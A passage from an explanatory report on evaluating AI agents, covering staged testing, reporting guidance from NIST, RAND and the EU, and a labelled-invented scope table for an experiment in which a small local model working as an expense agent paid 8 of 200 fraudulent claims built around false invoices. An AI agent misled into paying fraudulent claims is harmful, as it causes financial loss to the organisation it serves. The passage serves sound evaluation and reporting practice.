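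Staged testing has three main weaknesses. Changing one thing at a time can miss failures that need two changes together, such as a real duplicate receipt that causes trouble only in real accounting software. Testing a few combinations would help. Each step also needs many runs. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 4% to 8% requires about 550 fraudulent claims in each of the two conditions. Finally, the extra supervision in a pilot can hide failures, so the researcher should count the payments the assistant proposes, before anyone approves or rejects them.

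### What current guidance asks researchers to report

Official guidance is more helpful on what to record than on how far to generalise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the work of ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US. It recommends that evaluators define precisely what they measure, state what the test covers and excludes, and match test conditions to the conditions of use as far as is practical. The guidance focuses on tests of models' capabilities and leaves out agents, tests of how models tend to behave and the interpretation of results, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

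The same document notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help with all three.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a draft for comment in January 2026. The draft includes agent systems, and one of its practices is to report qualified claims. In their response, Princeton University researchers ask NIST to add that a single run does not establish reliable performance. They also want evaluators to state in their claims whether the agent will work alone or under human supervision, since 90% accuracy might be acceptable for an assistant whose work someone checks but not for an agent that pays insurance claims by itself.

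NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes another draft, which deals more directly with real-world impact. The draft sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments of AI systems, including agents, around an organisation's goals. The comment period ended on 6 October 2026.

Zhu and colleagues suggest stating the limits in the claim itself, for example that one model outperformed another "under the declared reference configuration". The minimum report they propose includes the versions of the harness, environment and evaluator, the resource limits, the retry rules and the uncertainty of the scores.

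### A statement of scope

A paper on the Harrow Lane experiment could put the necessary information in one table. The details below are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model build | An open-weight instruct model with 4 billion parameters, in a 4-bit Q4_K_M file identified by its digest. The paper gives the llama.cpp build number, chat template and random seeds. Temperature 0.2, context limit 8,192 tokens. |
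| Data | Twelve invented employees, 200 fraudulent claims and 200 matching genuine ones. A language model wrote the text and two people checked it. No real company's records. |
| Tools | The agent can read mail, search the staff directory and submit or pay claims in a mock finance system. It cannot run code. The paper includes the harness, system prompt and permission table. |
| Network | None. A script attempted outside connections before and during every run, and all attempts failed. |
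| Safeguards | The mock system enforces the permission table. No provider filters, account monitoring or human approval. |
| Result | One run per claim. The agent paid 8 of 200 fraudulent claims (4.0%, 95% Wilson interval 2.0% to 7.7%) and 188 of 200 genuine ones. |
| Claims supported | This build can pay fraudulent claims under these conditions. The interval covers similar invented claims in the same set-up. |
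| Claims excluded | The failure rate at any real company. The behaviour of the 16-bit original, of larger or hosted models, or of a product with safeguards. Resistance to attacks other than false invoices. The absence of any failure that the test did not find. |

The agent's handling of genuine claims shows that it could do the job, so lack of skill alone does not explain its refusals to pay fraudulent ones. A report should be specific about which conclusions the experiment does not support, because a general remark that results "may not generalise" leaves readers to guess which uses the researcher meant. Ghifiardi groups his study's limits by type of validity and states in the abstract that none of the results is a claim about production.

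Many people will read nothing but the abstract. If it states only that "AI agents pay 4% of fraudulent claims", they will apply the figure to products that the table explicitly excludes.
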